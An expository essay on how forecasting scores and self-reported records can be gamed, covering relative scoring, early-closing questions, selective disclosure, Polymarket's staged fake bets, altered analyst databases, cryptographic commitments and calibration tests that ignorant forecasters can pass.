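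### Keeping evidence back

Under relative scoring, a forecaster who helps her rivals worsens her own score. Suppose she has good evidence that an event has an 80% chance, while the crowd says 50%. Her expected Brier score is then 0.09 better than the crowd's. If she publishes the evidence and the crowd moves to 70%, her lead falls to 0.01. That loss of 0.08 equals the improvement in the crowd's expected Brier score, from 0.25 to 0.17.

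One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". The organisers of a Metaculus tournament on progress in AI, which had a $50,000 prize, required at least three comments from each participant after a disappointing first round. Sempere and Lawsen also found that the site's top ten forecasters commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they answered, with a median of 9%. The median looks low, but it can't by itself show that the scoring discouraged comments, because writing them takes time even when nobody is competing.

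Roesch agreed that forecasters have a reason to hide what they know, but pointed out that they can't hide their probabilities. If somebody with an excellent record suddenly reports 100% and gives no explanation, others will suspect that she knows something. A bare number is still much less useful than the reason for it. If one person knows that a minister is ill and another knows that his deputy opposes a treaty, others can't learn from their probabilities how to combine the two facts.

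Publishing false information can also be profitable. In July 2017, an outfit calling itself Delphi Analytica released a supposed poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. On PredictIt, a betting site, the price of a share that paid a dollar if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who investigated thought the people responsible mainly wanted to make fools of the press, and secondarily to profit from bets. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen did not consider false information an urgent problem on forecasting platforms, but they expected it to become one if the prizes grew.

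An organiser can encourage sharing by scoring a group together, so that each member benefits from the others' evidence. But if a group of ten splits its reward equally, each member keeps only a tenth of what her own work earns. Sempere and Lawsen propose a rule that rewards each forecaster partly for her own Brier score and partly for the crowd's. In the example above, with equal weight on the two, the forecaster would gain by publishing her evidence, because this would improve the crowd's score by 0.08 and leave her own unchanged.

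Under this rule, the organiser cannot fix the total prize money in advance, because if scores only determined shares of a fixed sum, a forecaster who helped a rival would again reduce her own share. The rule also gives her a small reason to exaggerate when the crowd's forecast is a simple average that includes her own. If nine others report 50% and she believes 80%, her best report is about 83%, because going above 80% moves the average closer to what she believes.

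### Questions the forecaster skips

An organiser can score forecasters on the questions they skip, instead of changing the reward for each answer. Sempere and Lawsen suggest using the crowd's median forecast until the forecaster makes her own, then averaging her scores over every question in the contest. In a contest of 100 questions, the forecaster with an edge of 0.03 on ten of them has an average edge of 0.003. Answering an eleventh, on which her edge is 0.02, raises that average to 0.0032. Easy questions no longer help her, and she has no reason to skip a question just because her edge on it is smaller than usual.

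If skipped questions are scored as though the entrant had given the crowd's forecast, an entrant who never answered a question would finish above many who worked hard, because the crowd's forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. The organiser can require a minimum number of answers, but people can meet the minimum by copying the crowd. In 2020, according to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, someone on Good Judgment Open needed more than 100 predictions and a place in the top 2% to become a Superforecaster. A forecaster with good ideas about 30 questions could pass 100 by copying the crowd on 71 others.

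Requiring everyone to answer every question removes the choice altogether, but it also reduces participation more than any other remedy. Himmelstein and colleagues describe a 2018 tournament in which volunteers could answer as many of the 188 questions as they liked. Even those who made at least five forecasts answered only 14 questions on average. The next season had 398 questions, and paid participants answered an average of 55. If either tournament had required an answer to every question, many people would presumably have left and others would have entered numbers without thinking.

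Roesch accepted that the dam question was a good example of imperfect incentives, but said that getting people to forecast at all had been "a much, much bigger problem" for his company. He expected recruiting forecasters to improve accuracy more than refining the score would. That is plausible for a platform that wants a good crowd forecast, because the crowd can still be accurate when some forecasters choose their questions badly. It is less persuasive for an employer who wants to use the leaderboard for hiring.

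### Scoring by the day

A forecaster can also make a question easier by waiting. Himmelstein and colleagues found that forecasts on questions lasting at least 12 weeks became steadily more accurate as the end approached. A platform that scored only each person's last forecast would reward those who answered on the final day.

Good Judgment Open's weighting by days covered discourages waiting, but Sempere and Lawsen proved that the weighting is not proper if the platform counts only the days until the question closes. The problem arises with questions that would close early if one particular outcome occurred.

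In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it does not happen by then it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. If the event happens, the question closes and the forecaster's report for those two weeks makes up her whole score. If it does not, the same report makes up only 2/52 of her score, and she can report 0% for the other fifty weeks. This is the earlier case of unequal weights, with w₁ = 1 and w₀ = 2/52, so her best report is

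0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

although she believes 10%. Impatience has a similar effect, but here even a perfectly patient forecaster gains by exaggerating. The shorter the early period, the worse the distortion. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, her best first-day report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they entered the 1% chance in their formula as 1 instead of 0.01.)

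Most questions produce a smaller effect. If an event has a 60% chance of happening at the midpoint of a question and no chance afterwards, an early report of 75% gives the best expected score. Sempere and Lawsen cite a Good Judgment Open question as evidence that the incentive affects real forecasts. The question was whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, and the crowd's early forecasts looked too high. They do not think anyone exaggerated on purpose. People may learn from their scores that high early forecasts do well. But nobody knows what the true probability was, and one question is very little evidence.

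When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company said it already knew about the flaw. It had reported it to IARPA during the original tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company's Superforecasters work on a private platform that uses a proper scoring rule. Good Judgment Open still multiplies scores by the share of days covered, so its leaderboard still has the flaw unless the site has changed how it counts days on questions that close early.

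The correction is to divide by the number of days the question was supposed to stay open. In the example, the two-week report would then count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happened, and the forecaster would do best to report 10%. Metaculus already did this in 2021, and it added an explanation to its FAQ after enough new users were surprised that questions that closed early earned few points. A forecaster with an edge of 0.02 a day on a question planned for 100 days earns 0.02 if it runs to the end and only 0.002 if it closes after ten days. A forecaster who wants a high total therefore has a reason to avoid questions that are likely to be settled soon.

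Daily scoring also rewards diligence. The chance that an event will happen before a deadline usually falls as the deadline approaches, if nothing has happened yet, so a forecaster who lowers her estimate every week will beat an equally good one who forgets. Lewis calls this grinding rather than talent, though he considers the effect minor. An organiser who wants to compare two people's judgment could score them only on days when both have just updated their forecasts, but this would discard most of the data.

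### Statistical corrections for difficulty

If forecasters do not all answer the same questions at the same time, a statistician can try to estimate how they would have done if they had. *An IRT forecasting model linking proper scoring rules to item response theory* points out that ordinary scores give a forecaster the same credit for a given probability whether a match is between the best and worst teams in the league or between two equal ones. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who answered different questions.

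Himmelstein and colleagues compared three ways of measuring skill, using the two seasons of the tournament described above. The simplest compares each person's accuracy with other people's on the same question. The second treats a forecast's accuracy as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's easiness, an adjustment for the time remaining, and random error. The third, an item-response model, also gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones more sharply.

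Merkle and colleagues argued in 2017 that forecasters' choice of questions is an important and often neglected part of their performance. Earlier tests of item-response models had used only the most popular questions, with especially active forecasters, but Himmelstein and colleagues included all the questions.

They split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how well people's accuracy in the earlier half predicted their accuracy in the later one. A correlation of 0 would mean that past accuracy didn't help predict the later ranking, and 1 would mean that it predicted the ranking perfectly.

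| Season | Forecasters | Average questions answered | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 326 volunteers | 14 of 188 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| 2019 | 547 paid online workers | 55 of 398 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.4 means that earlier accuracy accounts for about 16% of the differences in later accuracy, and a correlation of 0.66 for about 44%. The longer records in the second season may explain much of the improvement, though the two groups also differed. The paper's best models account for more than half of the differences between forecasters, but they also use intelligence tests, education and how often people forecast.

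The more elaborate measures helped identify good forecasters. When Himmelstein and colleagues used past performance to predict accuracy on later, held-out questions, the correlation in 2018 was 0.28 with the simplest measure, 0.36 with the second and 0.41 with the item-response model. In 2019 the correlations were 0.48, 0.55 and 0.55. Since the simplest measure already compared people within each question, much of the gain probably came from adjusting for when they made their forecasts. The choice of measure mattered less when combining forecasts. In 2019, giving more weight to better forecasters improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.339 to about 0.324 on the doubled scale, whichever measure identified them.

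Nobody rewarded the people behind these results for a high skill estimate. Doing so would create a new problem, because all three measures start by converting each Brier score into "normalized accuracy", which makes the data easier to model but is not a proper score. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a normalized accuracy of (2p − 1) × z(r), where z(r) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share r of the area below it. If she believes 70%, an honest report gives her an expected 0.21, while a report of 95% gives her 0.66. Her expected score rises without limit as her report approaches 100%. If a platform published rankings based on this measure, its users would have an incentive to exaggerate their confidence.

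In the first season, until about 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. This is useful to an organiser who keeps it to herself. If she announced that active forecasters would get more weight, people would make more forecasts without becoming more accurate, and the number would stop predicting accuracy.

Another correction doesn't require other forecasters. The forum post *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* calculates the score a forecaster should expect if her probabilities are right and compares it with the score she gets. If Ann reports 60% and Carl reports 85%, their forecasts imply expected scores of 0.24 and 0.1275. Ann's actual score matches her expected score, and the same would be true of anyone whose probabilities were right, however easy the questions.

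The post calls the idea very exploratory, and it would make a bad basis for rewards. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports r, her score exceeds the implied one by (p − r)(1 − 2r) on average. She minimizes this difference by reporting a number halfway between her belief and 50%, so if she believed 90%, she would do best to say 70%. Carl's average of 0.0575 is much better than the 0.1275 his forecasts imply, so this test rewards him for underestimating how likely his events were.

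### When the person who asks also answers

Fixed question sets and statistical corrections limit the forecaster's choice of questions, but a forecasting firm that writes its own can still pick ones that look harder than they are. Suppose it publishes forecasts on whether each of 50 embattled ministers will resign within a month. The newspapers are full of speculation, but only about 2% of ministers in this position resign in that time. The firm says 3% every time and expects an average Brier score of 0.0197. This will impress a client who had assumed that each case was close to even, but anyone who knew the base rate could expect a slightly better score, 0.0196, by saying 2% every time without following the news.

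Carl and this firm both get good scores from predictable events, but the firm also controls what its clients see. Relative scores don't help if there is no crowd to compare the firm with. A client can ask what a simple forecast based on past frequencies would have scored, or collect forecasts from other people before the firm reveals its own. He can also bring his own questions, which leaves the firm much less room to choose easy ones, although it can still turn down questions it doesn't like.

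Developers of AI systems face the same temptation when they design or choose the tests they report results on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a good result on a forecasting benchmark may not reflect good forecasting, because developers can tailor systems to the benchmark and its mix of questions may be unrepresentative. An independent benchmark that tests every system on the same unresolved questions removes most of the developer's choice, but the mix of questions still affects the scores.

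ForecastBench, which compares language models with human forecasters, illustrates how much the mix of questions can matter. It scores forecasters on the Brier Index, where always saying 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best language model was 2.7 percentage points behind. That gap was slightly more than the best models' improvement over the year to October 2025, which was 2.4 points. A score of 70.6% corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.086. Ann, who forecasts her events as well as anyone could, would have an index of 51%. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were, and a comparison between models released a year apart is fair only if they faced equally hard questions or somebody has corrected for the difference.

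Systems that took part in more than one round make such a correction possible. Suppose model A averaged a Brier score of 0.20 in the first round and model C averaged 0.09 in the second. C looks better by 0.11. But model B, which entered both rounds, scored 0.20 in the first and 0.10 in the second. If B did not change, the second round was easier by 0.10, and C is better than A by only 0.01. If B's developer improved it between the rounds without changing its name, the correction overstates how much easier the second round was and gives C too little credit.

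## Self-reported records: choosing which predictions count

A firm that writes its own questions still has to forecast before it knows the answers, so it can be wrong in public. A forecaster who discloses selectively avoids that risk by waiting for the outcomes before deciding which of her predictions to show, hide, reword or delete. She doesn't even need easy questions. If she guesses ten coin flips and shows only the five or so she gets right, she will appear never to be wrong.

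Being able to hide forecasts also changes what a forecaster should report. If she shows her rain forecasts only when it rains, she does best to report a 100% chance of rain every time. A forecaster whom the public checks only after a crisis has the same incentive to overstate the risk.

### Discarded accounts

A forecaster can get round a ban on deleting forecasts, such as Good Judgment Open's, by abandoning the whole account. If somebody opens 1,024 accounts and uses each to guess the same ten coin flips at random, each account has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting them all right. On average one account will, but there is a 37% chance that none does. If she instead gives each account a different one of the 1,024 possible sequences, exactly one will be perfect and another ten will have nine right out of ten. She can then close the rest.

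The owner of the 1,024 accounts always has a perfect record to show, and people who see only the surviving account will think she is very good. Even a forecaster who is right 90% of the time gets ten out of ten only about 35% of the time.

Discarding accounts takes much more work than deleting predictions. Someone who guesses coin flips and can delete her misses needs about forty guesses to show a flawless record of twenty. If she can only discard whole accounts, each extra flip doubles the number of accounts she needs, and the same record takes more than a million. A ban on deletion is therefore useful even on a site that can't stop people from opening new accounts. It won't stop modest cheating, though. If ten accounts each guess ten flips, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets eight or more right.

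### What cheap names cost

A forecaster can also keep one account at a time and drop it when its record turns bad. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in online communities. In their model, people meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Everybody can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can freely take a new one. If members treat newcomers well, people gain by cheating and returning under a new name. Members can prevent this by treating newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues". On eBay, for example, a seller might send goods to an established buyer at once but make a newcomer wait until the cheque clears.

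Honest newcomers are also distrusted at first. Distrusting newcomers only when somebody has just misbehaved would help little in a large community, where somebody misbehaves or makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that, under these conditions, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than initially distrusting all newcomers. If a tenth of the members leave each round and newcomers replace them, the community loses about 5% of the benefits of full cooperation.

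In their model, reputation is a reason to behave well, not evidence of skill. On a forecasting site, people also mistake honest newcomers for failed forecasters using new names. Suppose a site has 90 established forecasters and 10 real newcomers. Skill in each group is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an established forecaster's record reveals her skill exactly. Established forecasters take a new name if the audience would rate it higher than their record. As they switch, the audience lowers its opinion of new names, so fewer people gain by switching. This settles when the audience rates a new name at about 24. By then about 22 established forecasters have switched, and the audience gives the same rating to the real newcomers, whose average skill is 50.

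A site could charge a fee for each name, which would make 1,024 accounts expensive, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would also keep out honest people with less money. They propose instead that a trusted intermediary certify one pseudonym per person in each community. Encryption can keep the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. A cheat could still use other people's identities, but would have to borrow 1,023 of them to repeat the coin trick.

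### Whether silence gives the forecaster away

According to a well-known argument, a forecaster gains nothing by hiding bad results if the audience knows how many predictions she made. If she made ten and shows seven correct ones, the audience can work out that the other three were wrong, because she would have shown them if they had been right.

The argument takes more steps when results vary in quality. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains it for companies. The company with the best news announces it, so investors conclude that any silent company has worse news. The company with the second-best news then gains by announcing too, and so on down the list. Forecasters would publish their Brier scores for the same reason. Someone with a 0.04 would publish to avoid being taken for someone with a 0.49, and eventually only those with the worst score would have no reason to publish.

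Economists call this "unravelling". *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces the idea to 1981 articles by Grossman and Milgrom, and describes later work showing that unravelling fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence a person has and the person can't prove she has no more than she has shown. Most self-reported records meet both conditions.

A forecaster gains more by hiding a wrong prediction when the audience is less sure she made one. In a hypothetical election, half of all forecasters are skilled and pick the winner 80% of the time, while the others are right half the time. A correct prediction raises the probability that a forecaster is skilled from 50% to 62%, and a wrong one lowers it to 29%. If the audience knows she made a prediction and she won't show it, it should also put the probability at 29%. But if only half of forecasters made a prediction,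 a silent one may have nothing to hide, and the probability is 44%. If only one in ten made a prediction, it is 49%, so hiding a wrong prediction does almost no damage to her reputation. The audience also trusts forecasters who never made a prediction slightly less.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example of a seller who tests the quality of his goods. If the test is sometimes inconclusive, he can keep quiet about a bad result and let buyers think the test showed nothing.

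The number of predictions a forecaster made can matter more than the number she shows. An audience that sees five correct predictions of this kind should be 91% sure that she is skilled if they are all she made, but only 10% sure if she made ten and hid five wrong ones. Hardly anyone knows how many predictions a television commentator has made.

Audiences are often too trusting when someone withholds information, even when they should infer that it is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. People who follow a commentator rarely get that feedback, because nobody tells them about the predictions she left out.

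An audience's suspicion can also lead people to produce more evidence. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a 2009 model by Henry in which a researcher chooses how much costly research to do before reporting the results. If she works in private, she may do extra research because the audience assumes she is showing only her best results. A forecaster whose audience expects her to hide her misses has a similar reason to make more predictions, so that she has more correct ones to show.

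### Predictions too vague to be wrong

A forecaster who says there is "a real possibility" of a recession can protect her record without hiding any predictions. She can say she warned people if a recession comes, and that she only called it possible if it doesn't. If readers will accept any figure between 20% and 80% as her meaning, she can claim she meant 80% after a recession and 20% otherwise, for a Brier score of 0.04 either way. To average 0.04 honestly, she would need to forecast events about which she could correctly be 96% sure.

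Readers differ widely in the probabilities they attach to the same phrase. In a survey of about 1,700 people that Andrew and Michael Mauboussin published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018, the probabilities given for "a real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%. The people who choose the words can disagree just as widely. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers also ranged from about 20% to 80%.

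A missing deadline has the same effect. A prediction that a government will fall "sooner or later" can be proved right but never wrong.

It is hard for an outsider to compile a fair record for a politician or a commentator, because the outsider has to decide which sentences count as predictions and what probability each one expresses. If the record relies on examples that people remember or send in, their opinion of the commentator may determine the result. For example, if a commentator made 100 clear predictions and got 60 right, her admirers might send in 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which would make her look 82% accurate. Critics who did the reverse would make her look 33% accurate.

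A compiler can reduce this problem by choosing material by a fixed rule, such as every column the commentator published in a given six months. People who don't know the outcomes can then pick out the predictions and assign the probabilities. A language model could do this cheaply, but if its training data included later news, it might interpret an ambiguous sentence in light of what happened. The compiler should also publish how many statements he rejected as too vague, because otherwise a commentator could protect her record by being precise only when she was sure.

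### Staged wins

Someone who controls what an audience sees can also show it predictions that nobody made. In *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Long, Ostroff and colleagues (2026) reported that the prediction market Polymarket had paid mostly college-age creators to film themselves placing fake bets. The reporters examined 1,105 promotional videos that ten creators had posted on TikTok between December 2025 and mid-May 2026. In 778 of them, the creator appeared to place a bet. These bets totaled $1.9 million, and none was real. Polymarket had built the copies of its website that the creators used.

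In 118 videos, creators reacted to old footage or fake headlines that suggested they had won bets, for a total of almost $900,000. If they had really placed the bets, they would have lost more than $166,000. One student appeared to win $100,000 when President Trump said "McDonald's" in public in January, but the clip of Trump was two months old. According to Polymarket's public data, more than 50 accounts really made that bet in January, and all lost.

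Creators told Long and colleagues that Polymarket reviewed their videos, asked for new versions of any that were dull or obviously fake, and told them not to disclose that it was paying them. *Internal videos show how Polymarket trained creators on fake bets* (Angelo, 2026) later described a training video in which a marketing employee showed creators how to deposit "fake money". It also reported that the company often paid by the number of views, and that one creator received $10 per thousand. Payment by views rewards creators for looking like successful forecasters, regardless of their actual results.

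Polymarket responded that it was "committed to maintaining accurate, fair, and transparent markets". It said it was auditing its active promotional content to make sure it met the company's standards and legal disclosure requirements, according to *Polymarket allegedly faked trades. Chances are slim Trump admin investigates* (Grigera Naón, 2026). One former creator defended the videos by comparing them to fast-food commercials, in which the burger looks better than the one you buy. A consumer group has since sued the company, according to Kelley Drye's *All Bets are Off as Polymarket Faces Lawsuit Over Influencer Campaigns*.

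The ten creators were not a random sample, because a marketing contractor had singled out their videos for other people to repost. The figures may therefore not be typical of everyone Polymarket paid. But the evidence that these bets were fake is strong, partly because reporters could compare them with the public record of real trades. That record would have been less useful for detecting a creator who placed real bets from several accounts and filmed only the winning one.

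### Records that change afterwards

A record kept by a third party can still change. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven copies of I/B/E/S, a commercial database of stock analysts' recommendations, that they had obtained between 2000 and 2007. The copies should have agreed about the years they had in common, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched records differed from one copy to the next. Across all the copies, 15,828 recommendations had changed, for example from "buy" to "hold". Another 131,413 had disappeared, 74,214 had been added, and 23,838 had lost the analyst's name.

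The changes disproportionately affected bold recommendations and made analysts' past success seem to predict their future success better than it did. Ljungqvist and colleagues compared how recommendations from the most and least successful analysts performed over the following half-year. The performance gap was about 20% larger in the 2002 copy than in a corrected version of the 2007 copy.

None of this shows that analysts erased their mistakes. Thomson Financial, which ran the database, blamed most of the additions and deletions on its own clerks. A table translated brokerages' different rating terms into a common five-point scale. When a clerk overwrote an entry, every old recommendation that used that term could disappear. In September 2001 the database lost all 1,716 of one brokerage's "market perform" recommendations, which Thomson restored in November 2002.

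The altered recommendations are closer to selective disclosure. Thomson said most of them came from brokerages that had adopted a new rating scale and asked it to restate their old recommendations to match. A brokerage might have good reasons to want a consistent scale, but the database no longer showed the advice the brokerage's clients had received. After Ljungqvist and colleagues raised the problem, Thomson planned a version that would preserve the original ratings.

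### Fixing the set in advance

A trustworthy record needs at least a timestamp from somebody other than the forecaster, to prove that each prediction existed before the outcome. A public post will do, if the site shows when people edit or delete posts. But a forecaster may want to keep her prediction secret until the event, perhaps because her rivals would copy it. She can then use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

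1. She writes out the event, her probability, the deadline and the resolution source, and adds a long random number.
2. She puts the text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code. There is no known practical way to recover the text from the code, or to find a different text that gives the same code.
3. She publishes the code somewhere that records the date.
4. After the outcome she publishes the text and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code.

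Without the random number, a rival who guessed the wording could try every probability from 0% to 100% until the codes matched.

A commitment proves that she made the prediction in time and hasn't changed it since, but not that she made no others. Before a football match she could commit to both "Brazil will win" and "Brazil will not win", then reveal only the correct prediction. She could also publish 1,024 codes, one for each possible sequence of ten coin flips, and reveal only the sequence that came true. If she can publish the codes under different names or on different websites, the audience can't count the predictions she keeps hidden.

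She could put all her predictions into one document and publish a single code for it, so that she would have to reveal the whole list to prove any part of it. But she could still prepare several lists and reveal only the best one.

Advance registration closes this gap by fixing the full set of predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. The forecaster tells a registry how many predictions will count and when she will open them. If she fails to open one, the registry gives it a Brier score of 1, as though she had been certain and wrong. No forecast can score worse than that, so she never gains by leaving one sealed. Every forecast then counts whether or not the event happens, and her best report is again what she believes. Someone who registered 1,024 sequences of coin flips and opened only one would get an average score of almost exactly 1. (With the logarithmic score, the registry would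 have to cap the penalty, because she would rather leave a prediction sealed than accept an infinite one.)

A registry must also prevent people from registering the same questions under many names, a problem that Friedman and Resnick's single pseudonym is meant to solve. It needs rules, set in advance, for questions it has to cancel, but it can't stop a forecaster from registering only easy questions.

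Third-party logging achieves most of this without requiring forecasters to use cryptography. The organiser writes the questions, records each forecast when it arrives, and scores them all. Forecasters and clients have to trust the organiser not to alter the log. The organiser can make that easier by publishing a hash of the whole database every month and entering corrections as new, dated records instead of overwriting old ones. If Thomson had done this, a client with an old copy of I/B/E/S could have found out at once that past records had changed, though he could not have determined from the hash alone which version was right.

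## Good calibration without knowledge

Even a complete record can mislead people who judge it only by its calibration. FiveThirtyEight, a site known for its election and sports forecasts, published charts comparing its stated probabilities with what happened. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) reproduces one from 2019, in which events given about a 10% chance had happened 9% of the time, over 107,962 forecasts. A result like this lets readers trust the 10% figure, but it doesn't show how much the forecaster knows.

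In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. So is one who has noticed the pattern and says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. *Calibeating* compares these two, along with a third who knows the pattern but states it too cautiously:

| Forecast for wet days | Forecast for dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
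|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

To split the Brier score into these two parts, put all the days with the same forecast into one group. If the forecast was r and it rained on a fraction f of those days, the group's average Brier score is

f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = (r − f)² + f(1 − f)

The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the observed frequency f in place of the forecaster's belief. The first term measures calibration, and is zero if the forecast matches the frequency. The second measures refinement. It is zero if the days in the group all had the same weather, and 0.25 if half were wet. Averaging each term over all the groups, weighted by group size, gives the two parts of the overall score.

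The third forecaster is badly calibrated but much more useful than the first. Anyone who looks at her record can see that 75% means rain and 25% means no rain. Nobody can improve the first forecaster's record this way, because she gave wet and dry days the same forecast.

### Improving the record with a false forecast

A forecaster judged by calibration can gain by lying about an event even when she is almost sure what will happen. Suppose she gave ten events a 70% chance and only six happened. She is now 99% sure that another event will happen. If she gives it 70% and it happens, her record for that group rises to seven out of eleven, or 64%. If she does this three times and all three events happen, her record is nine out of thirteen, or 69%, which looks almost perfect. Under the Brier score, each lie would have raised her expected penalty from about 0.01 to 0.094.

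*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this trick works every time. The weather follows a three-day cycle. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 cycles, the number of wet days in her 50% group will differ from 50 by about four on average, by chance. A dishonest forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, she says 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If it doesn't rain, she says 50% on the third day, which she knows will be wet. Her 50% group gains exactly one wet day and one dry day in every cycle, so her calibration is perfect. Her average Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

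The example is artificial, but Haghtalab and colleagues proved that smooth calibration error, a common measure, has the same weakness for any long series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0% and 100%. An honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of events, while a dishonest forecaster can make hers grow far more slowly.

A forecaster who has to submit all her forecasts before learning any outcomes can't repair past errors, but she can still look better calibrated by being vague. Suppose she honestly gives ten events 80% and another ten 20%, and seven of the first ten happen and three of the second. Each group's count is one away from her forecast, so her average calibration error is 10 percentage points. If she had said 50% for all twenty, exactly half would have happened and her error would have been zero. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration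 Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved that under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never makes her calibration look worse, whatever the outcomes.

### Calibrated on any sequence

These forecasters had some knowledge and hid it. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also become calibrated, whatever the weather does, if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the paper without review because they thought the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

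The theorem holds even in the worst case, where an opponent controls the weather and wants to make the forecaster's predictions badly calibrated. If she doesn't randomize, he can work out her next forecast and make it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency. Randomizing prevents this because he has to choose the weather before he knows which forecast she will draw.

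Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and her opponent. Hart first supposes that the opponent has to announce his strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain each day and report it, rounded to one of a limited number of values. Over enough days, the frequency of rain at each forecast value will come close to that value, as it does for any honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

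The second step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a game with a finite number of strategies, if a player who knows her opponent's strategy can always achieve a certain average result, then she has a single randomized strategy that achieves it against every opponent, even when she doesn't know his strategy. A forecaster who knew how the weather was generated could always be calibrated, so there is a single randomized way of forecasting that is calibrated however the weather is generated. Hart showed that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. Getting the error down to 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 forecasts, and getting it down to 5 points takes at most 8,000.

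This proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't give one. Foster and Hart later found a simple one, in which new errors tend to offset old ones. The forecaster uses only round numbers such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and for each one tracks how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than it implies. If one of them is exactly right so far, she uses it. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring numbers where the lower has had too much rain and the higher too little, and picks one at random.

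For example, suppose it has rained on ten more days than implied by her forecasts of 60%, and on ten fewer than implied by her forecasts of 70%. She tosses a coin to choose between the two numbers. If it rains, the total error grows by 0.4 of a day if she said 60% and shrinks by 0.3 if she said 70%. If it stays dry, it shrinks by 0.6 if she said 60% and grows by 0.7 if she said 70%. Either way, the total error grows by only 0.05 of a day on average, which corresponds to a calibration error of 5 percentage points. If the two groups' errors differ in size, she picks the number with the smaller error more often. She can make the long-run error as small as she likes by using a finer scale of forecasts.

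Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster looks only at her past errors. She could apply the same method to unrelated events, such as a mixture of elections, football matches and storms. She doesn't need to randomize if the scorer scores nearby forecasts together, instead of treating 69.9% and 70% as unrelated.

### Other tests she can pass

The scorer could look for patterns that an overall calibration check misses. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. Checking only the days that follow two dry days would expose the flaw, because those days are always wet. But Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, describe a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a single randomized method can pass all such checks in the long run, even if they include every rule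 that a computer could apply.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the argument beyond calibration to other tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows nothing can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

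The reason is easiest to see in a one-day test. If it rains, the tester can fail someone who forecast a 1% chance of rain. But he must pass a forecast of 50% whether or not it rains, because otherwise he would fail an honest forecaster half the time when the true chance is 50%. An ignorant forecaster can therefore say 50% and pass. For longer tests, the proof again uses a game and a version of the minimax theorem.

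Olszewski and Sandroni removed the time limit for passing, so the tester can keep watching forever, as long as he fails a bad forecaster at some definite point and uses only the forecasts she actually made. Shmaya removed the requirement to fail her by a definite point, and proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any such test that mathematicians can define explicitly. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if she knows which tests the tester might use, because a random choice among them is another test of the same kind.

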